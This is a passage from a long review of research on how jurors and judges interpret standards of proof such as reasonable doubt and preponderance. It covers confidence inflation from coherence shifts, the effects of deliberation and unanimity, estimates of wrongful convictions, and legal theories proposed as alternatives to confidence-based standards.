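Dhami (2008), in *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, found a similar disagreement between methods in criminal cases. She compared direct ratings, thresholds derived from how bad each kind of error is, and a new method that treats "reasonable doubt" as a range of probabilities that fit the phrase more or less well. The three methods gave different, uncorrelated thresholds, so a person who was strict by one method was no more likely to be strict by another. Yet all three predicted verdicts equally well, which makes it hard to regard any one as the real threshold and the others as poor measurements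 of it.

People have long stated high thresholds for criminal cases. In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) asked judges across the United States, 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 students for their thresholds. The medians were 8.8, 8.6 and 9.1 chances out of 10, respectively. Close to a third of the judges, and slightly larger shares of the jurors and students, said they would need 10 out of 10. This is similar to the Erfurt result and suggests that many people answer with an ideal, since a judge who required certainty could never convict anyone.

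These figures have affected at least one real case. According to Judicature's *legal standards by the numbers*, a juvenile court found a boy guilty of robbery on the testimony of a single eyewitness, who had rated her certainty at "seven or eight". The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the finding, partly because the judges in Simon and Mahan's research had put proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. But those judges reported the probability they thought they required, which may not be the one they used.

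The jurors and students in the same research had also listened to a recorded homicide trial. Before deliberating, jurors who voted to convict put the probability of guilt at an average of 7.8 out of 10 if they gave their verdict first, and 6.8 if they gave the probability first. If everyone had convicted only above a threshold of around 8.6, both averages would have been higher than that. Simon and Mahan asked about thresholds only after the deliberations, when the average among those still in favour of conviction had risen to 8.3, so the mismatch may have narrowed as the jurors talked.

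More recent estimates from criminal cases are also lower than the thresholds people usually state. In Scurich's rape case, the implied threshold ended at 79%. Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, used the theft case with 102 Americans and got 69%. When a security guard also died and the charge included manslaughter, the figure was 75%, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) describe earlier research in which mock jurors raised their threshold for a murder charge, so it is unsettled whether the charge affects the threshold.

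Teitcher's second experiment, with 297 people, shows how imprecise these estimates are. The implied threshold for theft was 59% when the judge didn't mention a sentence and 80% when the judge announced 7 to 20 years in prison. Teitcher concluded that the sentence made no difference because the confidence intervals overlapped, but they overlap by only a fraction of a percentage point, and a direct comparison would be statistically significant. However, six groups allow 15 comparisons, so one such result could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that groups of about 50 people are too small to show whether the announced sentence affects the threshold.

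### Do people move the threshold to fit the verdict?

A juror who is 80% confident of guilt and wants to convict could avoid any inconsistency by deciding that 80% is enough. Lavie, Ganor and Feldman explain in *Adjusting Legal Standards* why this might happen. If people consider the legal standard together with the evidence, their interpretation of the standard should shift to fit their verdict, just as their view of the evidence does. Those who find for the plaintiff would come to think the standard is low, and those who find for the defendant would come to think it is high. If people instead assess the evidence first and then compare it with the standard, their interpretation of the standard should not change.

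To test this, researchers gave people in Israel one of two civil disputes, about an elderly man's alleged fall in a nursing home or an alleged promise to roof a parking space. Some participants first decided whether to dismiss the claim at the outset, under a low standard. A week later, everyone received more evidence and decided the whole case on the preponderance standard. After each decision, they expressed the standard as a percentage. As a benchmark, a separate group of 183 people expressed the standards as percentages without deciding a case.

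| Decision | Strength of the plaintiff's case | Stated threshold | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the claim proceed (189 people) | 65% | 55% | 68% |
| Dismissed it at the outset (28) | 41% | 64% | 68% |
| Final verdict for the plaintiff (236) | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Final verdict for the defendant (115) | 35% | 73% | 81% |

There is some sign that the threshold moves at the first stage, where people who let the claim proceed stated a threshold 13 points below the benchmark. But this could also be because people who already had a low threshold in mind were more likely to let the claim proceed, which Lavie and colleagues say they can't rule out.

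The hypothesis fails at the final verdict. Views of the evidence had moved further apart, as one would expect from a coherence shift, but the thresholds had moved closer together. People who found for the defendant even stated a lower threshold than people who found for the plaintiff, which makes their verdict harder to defend. Most of this difference came from participants who had let the claim proceed a week earlier and then rejected it. Lavie and colleagues suggest that these people were showing themselves that the claim was too weak to meet even a lenient standard. They also consider that people who let a weak claim through may simply tend to have low thresholds to begin with.

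In the third row of the table, people who found for the plaintiff rated the case at 76% on average but said the law required 79%. Their verdicts were legally defensible, but many of these people must have rated the case below the standard they thought applied.

Other studies weakly support the hypothesis. Among the Erfurt students, those who convicted had an average threshold 2.8 points lower than those who acquitted, and their reading of the legal standard was 3.3 points lower. In the Swiss study the difference was 2.5 points. All three differences could be due to chance. Lavie and colleagues report a gap of 5.4 points in Glöckner and Engel's criminal case and about 9 in Phillips's auditing study. If we accept the larger figures, people may lower their threshold a little, but not enough to explain how someone who states a threshold of 94% can convict at 80%.

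Most of this evidence concerns what people say about the threshold after deciding. Scurich's implied thresholds, which don't depend on what people say, moved much more. They moved in the opposite direction to the average probability of guilt, with a correlation of −0.97 across the eight pieces of evidence.

Noise in people's ratings could account for all of that correlation. Suppose that every juror convicts at a real belief of 68%, and that about two-fifths of the variation in reported probabilities is noise. On average, a juror's real belief would then lie two-fifths of the way from the reported figure to the group's average. A real belief of 68% would go with a report of about 89% after the first piece of evidence, when the average was 38.5%, about 71% when the average peaked at 64.6%, and about 79% at the end, when the average was 52.8%. Those are the implied thresholds that Scurich found.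 Two-fifths is a lot of noise, and the real explanation may be a mixture of noise and a shifting threshold, but a fixed threshold could produce these data.

### Inflated belief or an unused threshold?

Jurors might convict on too little evidence because their belief in guilt is inflated, because their threshold drops, or because they don't apply it. These studies give most support to the third explanation. The most lenient threshold the students had was their own reading of the legal standard, and 23 of the 61 who convicted fell short of it by their own holistic estimates, so inflated belief can't have brought them up to it. The other 38 met it. If we use the computed estimates instead, 36 meet it when the computation includes the missing witness and 19 when it leaves her out. On these figures, inflation accounts for a net 2 to 19 convictions, and the upper figure comes from the computation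 without her, which fits the law better.

The same person can both inflate their confidence and convict below their stated threshold. The average student who convicted thought a conviction required a 93% probability of guilt, put the probability at 80%, and gave answers about the evidence that implied 69% or 50%. The student's own estimate was already 13 points below the threshold, and inflation may have hidden a further 11 to 30 points.

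A more charitable reading is that the students never had the thresholds they stated. "95%" or "100%" may simply be what people say when asked how sure a court should be, while their verdicts followed a vaguer sense that the case was strong enough. The results from Switzerland fit this reading, since judges there know what figure the law expects. Schweizer suggests that people may have an intuitive threshold that the legal standard hardly affects, and notes that Israeli trial lawyers, who work under the preponderance standard, had an implied threshold of 70%, higher than the Swiss figure. This suggestion goes too far for criminal cases, where Glöckner and Engel found that stricter instructions do reduce convictions. Whether jurors ignored a 95% threshold or never had one makes little difference to a defendant, who can be convicted at lower confidence either way.

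One possible remedy is to make jurors state a probability of guilt before they vote, so that they notice if it falls below their threshold. This seemed to make people more cautious in Simon and Mahan's experiment. Before deliberation, 38% of jurors convicted if they gave a probability first, compared with 51% if they gave a verdict first. Among students, the figures were 9% and 20%. With jurors and students combined, the difference falls just short of the usual level of statistical significance. Even the jurors who gave a probability first and still convicted put the chance of guilt at only 6.8 out of 10 on average.

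## Does the effect appear in real juries and real convictions?

Most of the people in these experiments decided alone after reading a short file about an invented case, and their verdicts had no consequences. Many were students. Real jurors hear witnesses in person, often for days, and then try to agree on a verdict that may send someone to prison.

Using students is probably the least serious difference, since Carlson and Russo found that people waiting for jury duty also distorted evidence to suit the side they favoured. A long trial could strengthen or weaken the effect, because it gives jurors more evidence to distort but also more chances to notice something that doesn't fit. The prospect of punishing an innocent person might make jurors more careful, or it might give those who want to convict a stronger reason to feel certain. Experimenters can't easily find out which, because mock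 jurors know that their verdict won't affect a real defendant. The effect of group discussion is easier to study.

### Does discussion make people less sure?

Outside the courtroom, talking to others tends to make people more confident. Richard Gonzalez and a colleague found this in three studies published in 1995. Their results best fit the explanation that people grow more confident when they have to justify their choices to others, as jurors do throughout deliberation. In an experiment by Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller, 252 people estimated nine quantities, such as facts about US geography, alone or in pairs. According to the Association for Psychological Science (2012), the pairs were more confident and took less notice of other people's estimates, which eliminated any advantage of working together.

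Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, grouped people who had made judgements alone into imaginary pairs and took the answer of the more confident member. This was more accurate than relying on the better member alone, except on questions that most people got wrong, where it was less accurate. People were more confident in answers that more of the others would give, whether or not those answers were correct. A jury that follows its most confident members may therefore do well in ordinary cases and badly in misleading ones, such as those that rest on a sincere but mistaken eyewitness.

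In mock criminal trials, however, discussion often moves verdicts towards acquittal. *The Effect of Deliberation on Jury Verdicts* (Tait and Goodman-Delahunty) found this in a mock trial about an invented train bombing. *Juror characteristics on trial* (Lilley, Willmott and Mojtahedi, 2023) and *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* (Willmott and Woodhams, 2025) are British studies that used filmed reconstructions of real rape trials, each a little over 20 minutes long. Both recorded every juror's private verdict before and after deliberation.

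| Study | Jurors | Guilty votes before | Guilty votes after | Juries that convicted / acquitted / hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilley and colleagues | 108 | 55.6% | 50.0% | 2 / 4 / 3 |
| Willmott and Woodhams | 156 | 35.9% | 27.6% | 2 / 9 / 2 |

In both studies, juries convicted less than half as often as their members would have alone. In the second, 16 of the 56 jurors who first favoured conviction switched to acquittal, while only 3 of the other 100 switched to conviction. But some of the 16 may have switched just to join the majority, since most jurors favoured acquittal at the start. In the first study, where a small majority favoured conviction, 15 of those 60 jurors switched to acquittal and 9 of the other 48 switched to conviction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When nearly everyone favours conviction at the start, discussion may change very little. In *The impact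 of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, 87.6% of 275 mock jurors voted guilty before deliberation and 86.9% afterwards.

These are changes in verdicts, and a juror can change sides without becoming any less confident. Lilley and colleagues asked jurors to rate their certainty from 1 to 10, then counted certainty in a guilty verdict as positive and certainty in a not-guilty verdict as negative. The median fell from 5.5 to 1, and they concluded that jurors had become less confident of guilt. But after deliberation exactly half of the jurors voted guilty, so the median was the midpoint between the scores of the least certain juror on each side and did not measure how certain the other 106 were. Many jurors on both sides were still quite sure of their verdicts. The middle half of the scores spanned 16 points on a scale from −10 to 10, which is possible only if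 at least half of the jurors rated their certainty at 6 or more.

Deliberation can also change verdicts without changing how jurors interpret the evidence. In *Keep your Bias to Yourself*, Ruva and Guenther (2017) studied 648 mock jurors in 126 juries. Some of the jurors had read slanted news coverage before the trial. Juries that mixed people with different slants reached less biased verdicts, but deliberation had little or no effect on jurors' biased interpretation of the evidence. Jurors who had read no slanted coverage also seemed to pick up bias from those who had.

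Deliberation may correct a leaning towards guilt better than a leaning towards innocence. In an experiment by Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy, described in Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, 495 students in 96 juries watched an edited trial of a woman accused of killing a baby. Jurors who had read coverage hostile to the defendant became less likely to vote guilty after deliberating, and ended up about as lenient as those who had read none. When everyone on a jury had read coverage hostile to the prosecution, deliberation made them even less willing to convict. Ruva and Coy suggest that jurors remind one another about reasonable doubt.

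Some mock jurors clearly apply the standard in this way. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, two of four small juries acquitted, although several of their members said they believed the defendant was guilty. One explained that her jury had gone against its "natural instincts". The Erfurt students, who decided alone, often convicted below the threshold they stated. A few minutes of discussion might have stopped some of them.

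### Twelve people who must agree

A unanimity rule could offset confidence inflation even if discussion did nothing to reduce it. In the tied case from earlier, only jurors who leaned towards guilt passed the 91% threshold. Suppose half of all jurors lean each way and nobody changes their mind. A juror deciding alone would convict half the time. The chance that 12 such jurors would all vote to convict is (1/2)^12, or 1 in 4,096.

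The protection weakens as more jurors lean the same way. All 12 will vote to convict in about 7% of trials if 80% of jurors lean towards guilt (0.8 to the twelfth power), and in about 54% if 95% do. The protection is also weaker when the verdict doesn't have to be unanimous. According to *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions*, six Australian jurisdictions accept a majority of 11 to 1 or 10 to 2 for some offences if the jury can't agree in time. With 80% leaning towards guilt, at least 10 of the 12 would vote to convict in about 56% of trials.

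This arithmetic assumes that jurors make different mistakes. If a vivid prosecution witness pushes all 12 towards convicting, their agreement adds little protection. The rule also blocks correct convictions. When it blocks a conviction, the jury usually hangs, perhaps leading to a retrial, rather than acquitting.

Real jurors do change their votes. If they didn't, juries that began divided would nearly always hang, yet Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found that only 8.8% of juries hung, even though the researchers had chosen two of their four courts because of concern about hung juries. Requiring unanimity protects defendants well when jurors with doubts persuade the others, but if a confident majority wears those jurors down, a jury might convict almost as readily as a typical juror would.

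### Judges and juries on the same cases

Real trials let us compare a group's verdict with one person's. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges what verdict they would have given in cases that juries were deciding. In 2000 and 2001, Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the study in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, where judges answered before hearing the jury's verdict. The table counts each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

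| | Kalven and Zeisel (3,576 trials) | Eisenberg and colleagues (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. Sampling error is about ±1.4 percentage points for the first figure and ±5 for the second, but neither set of trials was a random sample. Agreement in the later study varied from 64% in Washington to 89% in the Phoenix court, where juries convicted slightly more often than judges would have.

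Juries convict less often than judges overall, though we might expect the opposite if confidence inflation made juries convict too readily. But judges may inflate their confidence too, and they decide without 11 other people to hold them back. The gap is therefore what we would see if both judges and jurors were overconfident and the need for unanimity partly corrected for this in juries. Eisenberg and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that judges need less evidence to convict. Kalven and Zeisel also thought that juries feel free in close cases to follow values outside the law (Farrell and Givelber, 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*). Group decision-making probably isn't the whole explanation, since preliminary results in PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?* suggest that judges are more severe even than jurors who decide alone.

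The later study also asked judges and jurors to rate the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. In the 26 cases where judges rated it as weak (1 or 2), they would have convicted in 7 and juries convicted in 12. In the 29 cases where jurors rated it as weak, juries convicted in 5 and judges would have convicted in 12. Each group's verdicts matched its own ratings better than the other group's ratings, as we would expect if coherence shifts had occurred. But the same pattern would appear if judges and jurors simply disagreed about the evidence and decided accordingly. We can't tell which explanation is right, because jurors rated the evidence after the verdict and judges rated it when they gave the verdict they would have reached.

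### How many verdicts are wrong?

Agreement rates can provide a rough limit on accuracy. Suppose that judges and juries are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Excluding hung juries, agreement in the later study was 77%, which gives p = 87%. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used a more general version of this formula and concluded that at most 87% of the verdicts were correct. The true figure could be lower because judges and juries hear the same evidence and probably make some of the same mistakes, which raises their rate of agreement. The 87% limit could be too low if juries were more accurate than judges, but Spencer thought this unlikely.

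Using a more elaborate model, Spencer estimated that 10% of the convictions were wrong and that juries acquitted 14% of guilty defendants. Each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true share of wrongful convictions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The estimates imply about 7 false convictions and 10 false acquittals per 100 trials. They depend on the model's assumptions, and Spencer warns against applying results from these cases to other trials, even in the same four places.

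Exonerations, in which officials decide that a convicted person is not legally responsible for the crime, are more direct evidence. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the US from 1973 to 2004. Only 117 of them, or 1.6%, were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. But many had arrived on death row recently, and others had been resentenced to life in prison. Once these prisoners no longer faced execution, lawyers and courts paid less attention to their cases, and their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of the rate on death row.

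Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. For each point in time after conviction, they calculated the chance of exoneration among prisoners who were still under threat of execution. They combined these chances to estimate that, if all the prisoners had stayed under threat, 4.1% would have been exonerated within 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

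The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. Gross and colleagues suspect that courts are more likely to spare prisoners whose guilt is in doubt. If prisoners with reduced sentences had twice the average chance of exoneration and executed prisoners had none, the estimate would be 4.4%. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, it would be 3.7%. Gross and colleagues consider 4.1% conservative, since some innocent prisoners never clear their names, but they say the estimate can't be extended to other crimes.

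### Why these errors can't be blamed on inflation

An error rate of 4.1% is compatible with jurors who weigh the evidence perfectly and convict only when guilt is at least 95% probable. Spencer's estimate of 10% would be harder to reconcile with that threshold, but his margin of error includes rates below 5%.

Even an error rate that was clearly too high could have causes other than coherence shifts. Jurors tend to trust confident eyewitnesses too much, so they may convict an innocent person without their view of the witness shifting. They may also find a false confession convincing because they can't imagine confessing to something they hadn't done. Gross and colleagues suggest that the authorities are more willing to pursue a difficult case with weak evidence when someone has been killed. The same jurors would then make more mistakes in murder trials than in theft trials, even if they reasoned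 the same way in both. About 95% of felony convictions come from plea bargains, in which no juror weighs the evidence.

Exonerations also leave out much of the harm Simon describes. If jurors inflate their confidence and convict a guilty man on evidence that warrants only 70% confidence, they have violated the standard of proof, but nobody will exonerate him. So the share of convictions that inflation causes could be higher or lower than 4.1%.

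False acquittals are even harder to count, because lawyers and courts rarely reinvestigate a case after the defendant goes free. This makes it hard to test Kahan's prediction that bias in weighing evidence produces more false convictions than false acquittals under a 95% threshold. Spencer's estimates suggest the opposite, but they include errors from all causes, and Kahan's simulated cases were mostly close or weak.

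### What would count as evidence from real trials?

Researchers would need to know how jurors rated each piece of evidence when they first heard it, and how those ratings changed as the jurors moved towards a verdict. A court could let researchers collect private ratings after each witness and again before and after deliberation. Because giving ratings might affect jurors, the court would have to choose at random which trials to include. Four Arizona courts agreed to something similar, according to *Speaking Rights*. For all their civil jury trials between June 1997 and January 1998, they decided at random whether jurors could discuss the evidence during the trial.

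Researchers would also need to know who was guilty. For crimes that leave biological evidence, laboratories could test stored samples from every case, including acquittals, instead of only the cases that a lawyer reopens. Researchers could then check how well calibrated jurors are, and whether those whose ratings shifted most are the most overconfident. Comparing jurors within the same trial would help, since they all heard the same evidence.

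That would still be a correlation. To show that coherence shifts cause wrongful convictions, researchers would have to find a procedure that reduces the shifts without otherwise affecting the verdict, and courts would have to assign it to trials at random. Carbone's attempt to reduce the shifts by having jurors play devil's advocate failed even in the laboratory. The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of convictions that are wrongful from 10% to 5%, researchers would need to know whether the defendant was actually guilty in about 430 convictions per group. To detect a fall from 4% to 2%, they would need more than 1,100 per group.

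## Should a standard of proof rest on confidence at all?

If jurors can become more confident without any new evidence, perhaps the law should define proof by the evidence rather than by their confidence. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued for this for reasons that would apply even if jurors were well calibrated. In science, he wrote, researchers use a standard of proof to decide when the evidence entitles them to treat a claim as proved, and their confidence should follow from that. A juror who must convict if she feels firmly convinced does the reverse, treating her confidence as the proof. Laudan's complaint, "Never mind how they arrived at their high confidence, we have a proof," is quoted in Dei Vecchi's *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*.

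Most of the explanations of reasonable doubt that Laudan collected from American judges and lawyers describe a state of mind. A credulous juror will reach that state sooner than a sceptical one who has heard the same evidence.

Laudan also distinguished false verdicts from invalid ones. A verdict is invalid if the fact-finder gives the evidence more or less weight than it deserves, or misunderstands how strict the standard is. A juror who overrates weak evidence and convicts a guilty man reaches a true but invalid verdict. Coherence shifts give Laudan's objection practical force because they often make fact-finders more confident than the evidence justifies.

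Dei Vecchi accepts this part of the objection but thinks the standard is still defensible. On his reading, proof beyond reasonable doubt gives fact-finders two duties. They must assess the evidence rationally, and then decide whether it is good enough for them to take responsibility for a conviction. A juror who dismisses an alibi only because she is already leaning towards guilt has broken the first duty, however sure she feels. Other people could in principle catch the mistake, but they usually can't in practice because juries in most common-law trials deliberate in private and give no reasons.

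### Personal conviction as the standard

French and German law accept the subjectivity that Laudan wanted to remove. Under the French code as it stood in 2008, judges did not have to explain how they became convinced. They had to search their conscience and answer one question, "Are you personally convinced?" The leading German case concerned a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, a daughter of the last tsar. The Federal Supreme Court held that even a very high probability is not enough, and that a judge may begin with doubts but must overcome them. A coherence shift can overcome a judge's doubts, and the judge can't easily tell it from a good reason.

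The American scholars Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin called the continental approach "downright bizarre" and urged Europeans to adopt the American civil standard. Michele Taruffo, an Italian scholar, replied that they had taken scattered remarks out of context and relied on a naive idea of probability.

Engel defends personal conviction on psychological grounds. Courts have to decide complicated cases on incomplete evidence, and he thinks intuition handles such cases better than conscious calculation. Intuition still has to be careful, and in his view the law achieves this by making judges and jurors feel responsible. Few lawyers become judges, for instance, and those who do take office in a ceremony and speak in the people's name. Research on accountability suggests that people who expect to answer for a decision put in more effort and think in more complex ways. By contrast, Engel suggests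 that an instruction to follow the preponderance of the evidence relieves jurors of some of that responsibility.

He acknowledges that nobody checks afterwards whether the instruction worked in a given case, and that stereotypes or clever lawyers can mislead intuition. He also cites research in which professional judges assessed eyewitnesses only slightly better than laypeople did but were far more confident. That is a problem for a system in which the judge's conviction is the test.

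Responsibility may well make people stricter, as Engel's experiments with different instructions suggest, but strictness doesn't help much if confidence is a poor guide to guilt. Jellema (2023), in *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown*, imagines a fact-finder who rolls a ten-sided die and convicts only on a 10. If 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, this fact-finder will on average convict 100 people, 20 of them innocent, and acquit 720 of the guilty. The procedure is hardly lenient, but the people it convicts are no more likely to be guilty than the people it acquits. Real judges do far better than a die, but requiring them to be more confident helps less when their confidence depends less on the evidence.

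### A numerical probability

Courts could instead ask for a numerical probability. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, argue that the laws of probability help judges avoid contradictions that could lead to injustice, though they don't claim that a full Bayesian calculation is necessary or sufficient. Laudan rejected numerical standards along with verbal ones. He doubted that he or most jurors could reliably put a probability on a single past event, and he thought the number would only measure the strength of their belief.

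The laws of probability do little to prevent inflation, because they constrain how a person's beliefs fit together but not the figures she starts with. In the tied case from earlier, the juror who leaned towards guilt multiplied her distorted likelihood ratios correctly and arrived at 94%, so a check for contradictions would find nothing wrong. Item-by-item calculation can make such estimates less extreme, but it also gave some of the Erfurt students who had acquitted a probability of guilt above their own thresholds.

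A more promising idea is to define the standard by evidential probability, the degree of belief a reasonable person would have on the same evidence, whatever the actual juror believes. This is close to what warranted probability means, so an inflated belief fails the test by definition. But the standard is hard to apply in the jury room, because a juror whose view of the evidence has shifted will sincerely report that a reasonable person would be 94% sure. Jellema asks how two jurors could settle a disagreement about what the evidence supports, and points out that without an answer, each may fall back on whatever seems justified to them.

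### Would the belief survive more evidence?

Several legal theorists want the belief in guilt to be robust as well as strong. Jellema shows that they use "robust" in two senses, and one holds up much better against confidence inflation than the other.

In one sense, a belief is robust if new information would hardly change it. Suppose you find a coin and consider every possible bias equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50%, but nine heads in a row would raise it to 91%. If you had first tossed the coin 90 times and seen 45 heads, the same run of nine would raise it only to 54%. The second belief is more robust because it rests on more evidence.

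Criminal investigations differ from repeated coin tosses. Jellema takes up an argument by the legal scholar David Hamer that further investigation often makes a belief less robust, because investigators replace a vague account with a precise one, which is easier to refute. Evidence that the defendant arrived after 10 a.m. refutes the claim that he was there between 9 and 9:15, but not the claim that he was there sometime between 9 and 5.

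With jurors, coherence shifts cause a worse problem by making beliefs harder to change. In the earlier case, the warranted probability was 67%, but the leaning juror saw it as 98%. If a new defence witness then gives testimony with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, a juror who weighs it properly drops from 67% to 33%. The leaning juror gives it half its proper weight, treating the ratio as 1/2, and drops only to 96%. If courts tested for robustness in this sense, they would therefore accept the inflated belief and reject the sound one.

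Jellema defends the other sense, in which a belief is robust if the fact-finder can justifiably assume that nobody has overlooked evidence, arguments or explanations that favour the defendant. Jurors would then have to consider how good the investigation was, including whether the police interviewed an important witness, whether the defence had the means to challenge the prosecution's story, and whether that story was specific enough to test. Investigators can look for uneven footprints in the garden if the prosecution claims that a burglar with a limp came in that way, but not if it claims only that he got in somehow.

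In Jellema's view, if there are serious gaps in the information, a juror who puts the probability of guilt at, say, 96% can't rely on that number at all and should acquit. He doesn't ask the juror to lower it to 85%, because nobody knows which way the missing information would point.

This version offers real protection, because other people can check some of the facts it depends on. For example, whether the police interviewed the neighbour doesn't depend on how certain anyone is that the defendant is guilty. But someone must still judge whether an omission in the investigation matters. In a constraint satisfaction network, "the investigation was thorough" and "the defendant is guilty" support each other, so we should expect a juror who leans towards guilt to find the investigation more thorough than it was. A specific story can also mislead. The claim that the defendant killed the victim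 with a hammer at 5 p.m. after a quarrel over a loan is more vivid than the claim that the defendant killed the victim, but it can't be more probable.

Laudan objected to giving defendants the benefit of missing evidence. A high threshold already favours them, he argued, and a second advantage only adds false acquittals. Jellema replies that a high threshold distributes errors as intended only if fact-finders' beliefs track guilt, and that those beliefs can't be expected to track guilt when important evidence is missing.

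Who is right depends on how many of the affected defendants are guilty. Suppose juries would otherwise convict 100 people after poor investigations. If 80 of them are guilty, acquitting them all frees four guilty people for every innocent person spared, which Blackstone would have accepted. If 96 are guilty, it frees 24 for every innocent person spared. The requirement is justified under his ten-to-one ratio only if fewer than 91 of the 100 are guilty.

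### No plausible account of innocence

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo would replace the probability threshold with a comparison of explanations. According to Ho's *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, their theory holds that the prosecution proves its case beyond reasonable doubt if there is a plausible explanation consistent with guilt and none consistent with innocence. In a civil case, having the more plausible explanation is usually enough.

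This rule could prevent some convictions that a test of confidence would allow. A juror who feels nearly certain of guilt must still acquit if they can describe a believable way the defendant could be innocent. The Erfurt students who convicted Hans of theft put the probability of guilt at 80% on average. To convict him under Allen and Pardo's rule, they would also have had to find it implausible that his sister-in-law gave him the money.

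People who lean towards guilt find innocent explanations less believable. In Simon's mock criminal trial, those who went on to convict began with a mildly favourable view of the exculpating evidence and ended up rejecting it. Many of them might have called the innocent explanation plausible at the start, yet might honestly have said by the end that no plausible one existed. A rule that allows conviction only when no innocent explanation is plausible therefore moves the problem from jurors' confidence in guilt to their judgement of what is plausible. The rule may still reduce the problem somewhat, because jurors must come to find the innocent explanation implausible, not just less plausible than the guilty one.

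Simon, in *Thin empirics*, tends to agree that relative plausibility is the best account of legal proof, but he criticises Allen and Pardo for offering no testable hypotheses or data. Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, answer other critics by arguing that rival accounts explain legal proof less well. But an accurate account of how jurors reason would include their mistakes. *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* (2019) treats the theory as a promising starting point for advising fact-finders, partly because explanation is a natural idea. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* also credits the theory with modelling well how jurors process information. Coherence shifts also come naturally, and neither the naturalness of explanation nor the theory's accuracy about jurors protects against them.

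### Coherence as the norm

The philosopher Paul Thagard and the legal theorist Amalia Amaya go further and treat coherence as what justifies a verdict. Dahlman and Mackor (2019), in *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*, set out Thagard's principles. A hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains, but less so if it needs many extra assumptions. Contradictory claims do not cohere, and neither do rival explanations of the same fact. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own. The fact-finder should accept the set of claims that best satisfies these constraints together.

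This is essentially the process by which psychologists explain coherence shifts. If coherence is the only measure of a good verdict, the juror in the earlier identification-and-alibi network improved her reasoning thirteenfold without any new evidence. Giving observations special status helps only a little, because it secures the fact that a witness said she saw the defendant, but the juror's judgment of whether the witness was right still depends on her other beliefs.

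Amaya adds two principles for criminal cases. Hypotheses compatible with innocence get some acceptability of their own, and the fact-finder may accept guilt only if its justification meets the reasonable-doubt standard. The first principle could matter a lot in a close case. In the same network, "guilty" started at 0.2 and "not guilty" at 0.1. If "not guilty" got an extra 0.2, it would start ahead at 0.3, and the feedback would probably strengthen the alibi instead of the identification. The juror could end up just as overconfident as before, but in favour of acquittal. In close cases, this would protect innocent defendants but also free guilty ones.

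Amaya acknowledges that people inflate some explanations and deflate others to make everything fit, so she judges the fact-finder as well as the result. In Amaya (2013), *Coherence, Evidence, and Legal Proof*, a belief is justified only if an epistemically responsible fact-finder, who would actively look for alternatives, might hold it because of its coherence. The Dutch psychologist Peter van Koppen goes further, arguing that fact-finders should try to refute every scenario, including their favourite, and look for facts that one scenario can explain and another can't.

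Detectives would do well to search for such facts, but jurors mostly have to work with what the lawyers give them. Carbone's mock jurors showed just as much coherence shift when they played devil's advocate, so there is little reason to expect a remedy to work if it consists of thinking about the same evidence again.

Basing the standard of proof on coherence doesn't avoid the difficulties with probability either. Dahlman and Mackor find support for the view that coherence can be translated into probability without loss, although Mackor doesn't conclude that fact-finders should switch to probabilities. If that view is correct, an inflated judgement of coherence amounts to an inflated probability.

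### Do written reasons check a verdict?

A court can also keep the standard and change the procedure. Engel regards the duty to write reasons as the most important objective element in continental law. The reasons needn't describe how the judge reached the decision, but he argues that a judge who expects to write them will see the case differently from the start. Austria and Spain also require juries to give reasons. Spanish jurors answer a list of factual questions and say which evidence they relied on for each.

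The timing of a written justification could be important. By the time jurors have a verdict, their view of the evidence has probably shifted to fit it, so they should find it easy to write a justification that is sincere and persuasive. *Diverging Decisions* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which giving reasons reduced the influence of emotion on judges only when they gave them before deciding.

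They then ran two experiments of their own, using the civil standard. In the first, 267 people read about a maid who was suing her former employer for telling a country club that he suspected her of stealing jewellery, which had since turned up in his home. One group gave an ordinary verdict. Two other groups also wrote down the support for each side, either before or after the verdict. A fourth group gave a "special verdict" by answering four yes-or-no questions, and their answers determined who won.

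Writing reasons, whether before or after the verdict, made no clear difference to verdicts or confidence. Compared with the special-verdict group, the odds of a verdict for the maid were 12.9 times as high among people who gave an ordinary verdict, 11.9 times as high among those who wrote reasons afterwards, and 4.8 times as high among those who wrote reasons first. The groups were so small that a moderate effect of writing reasons first could easily have gone undetected.

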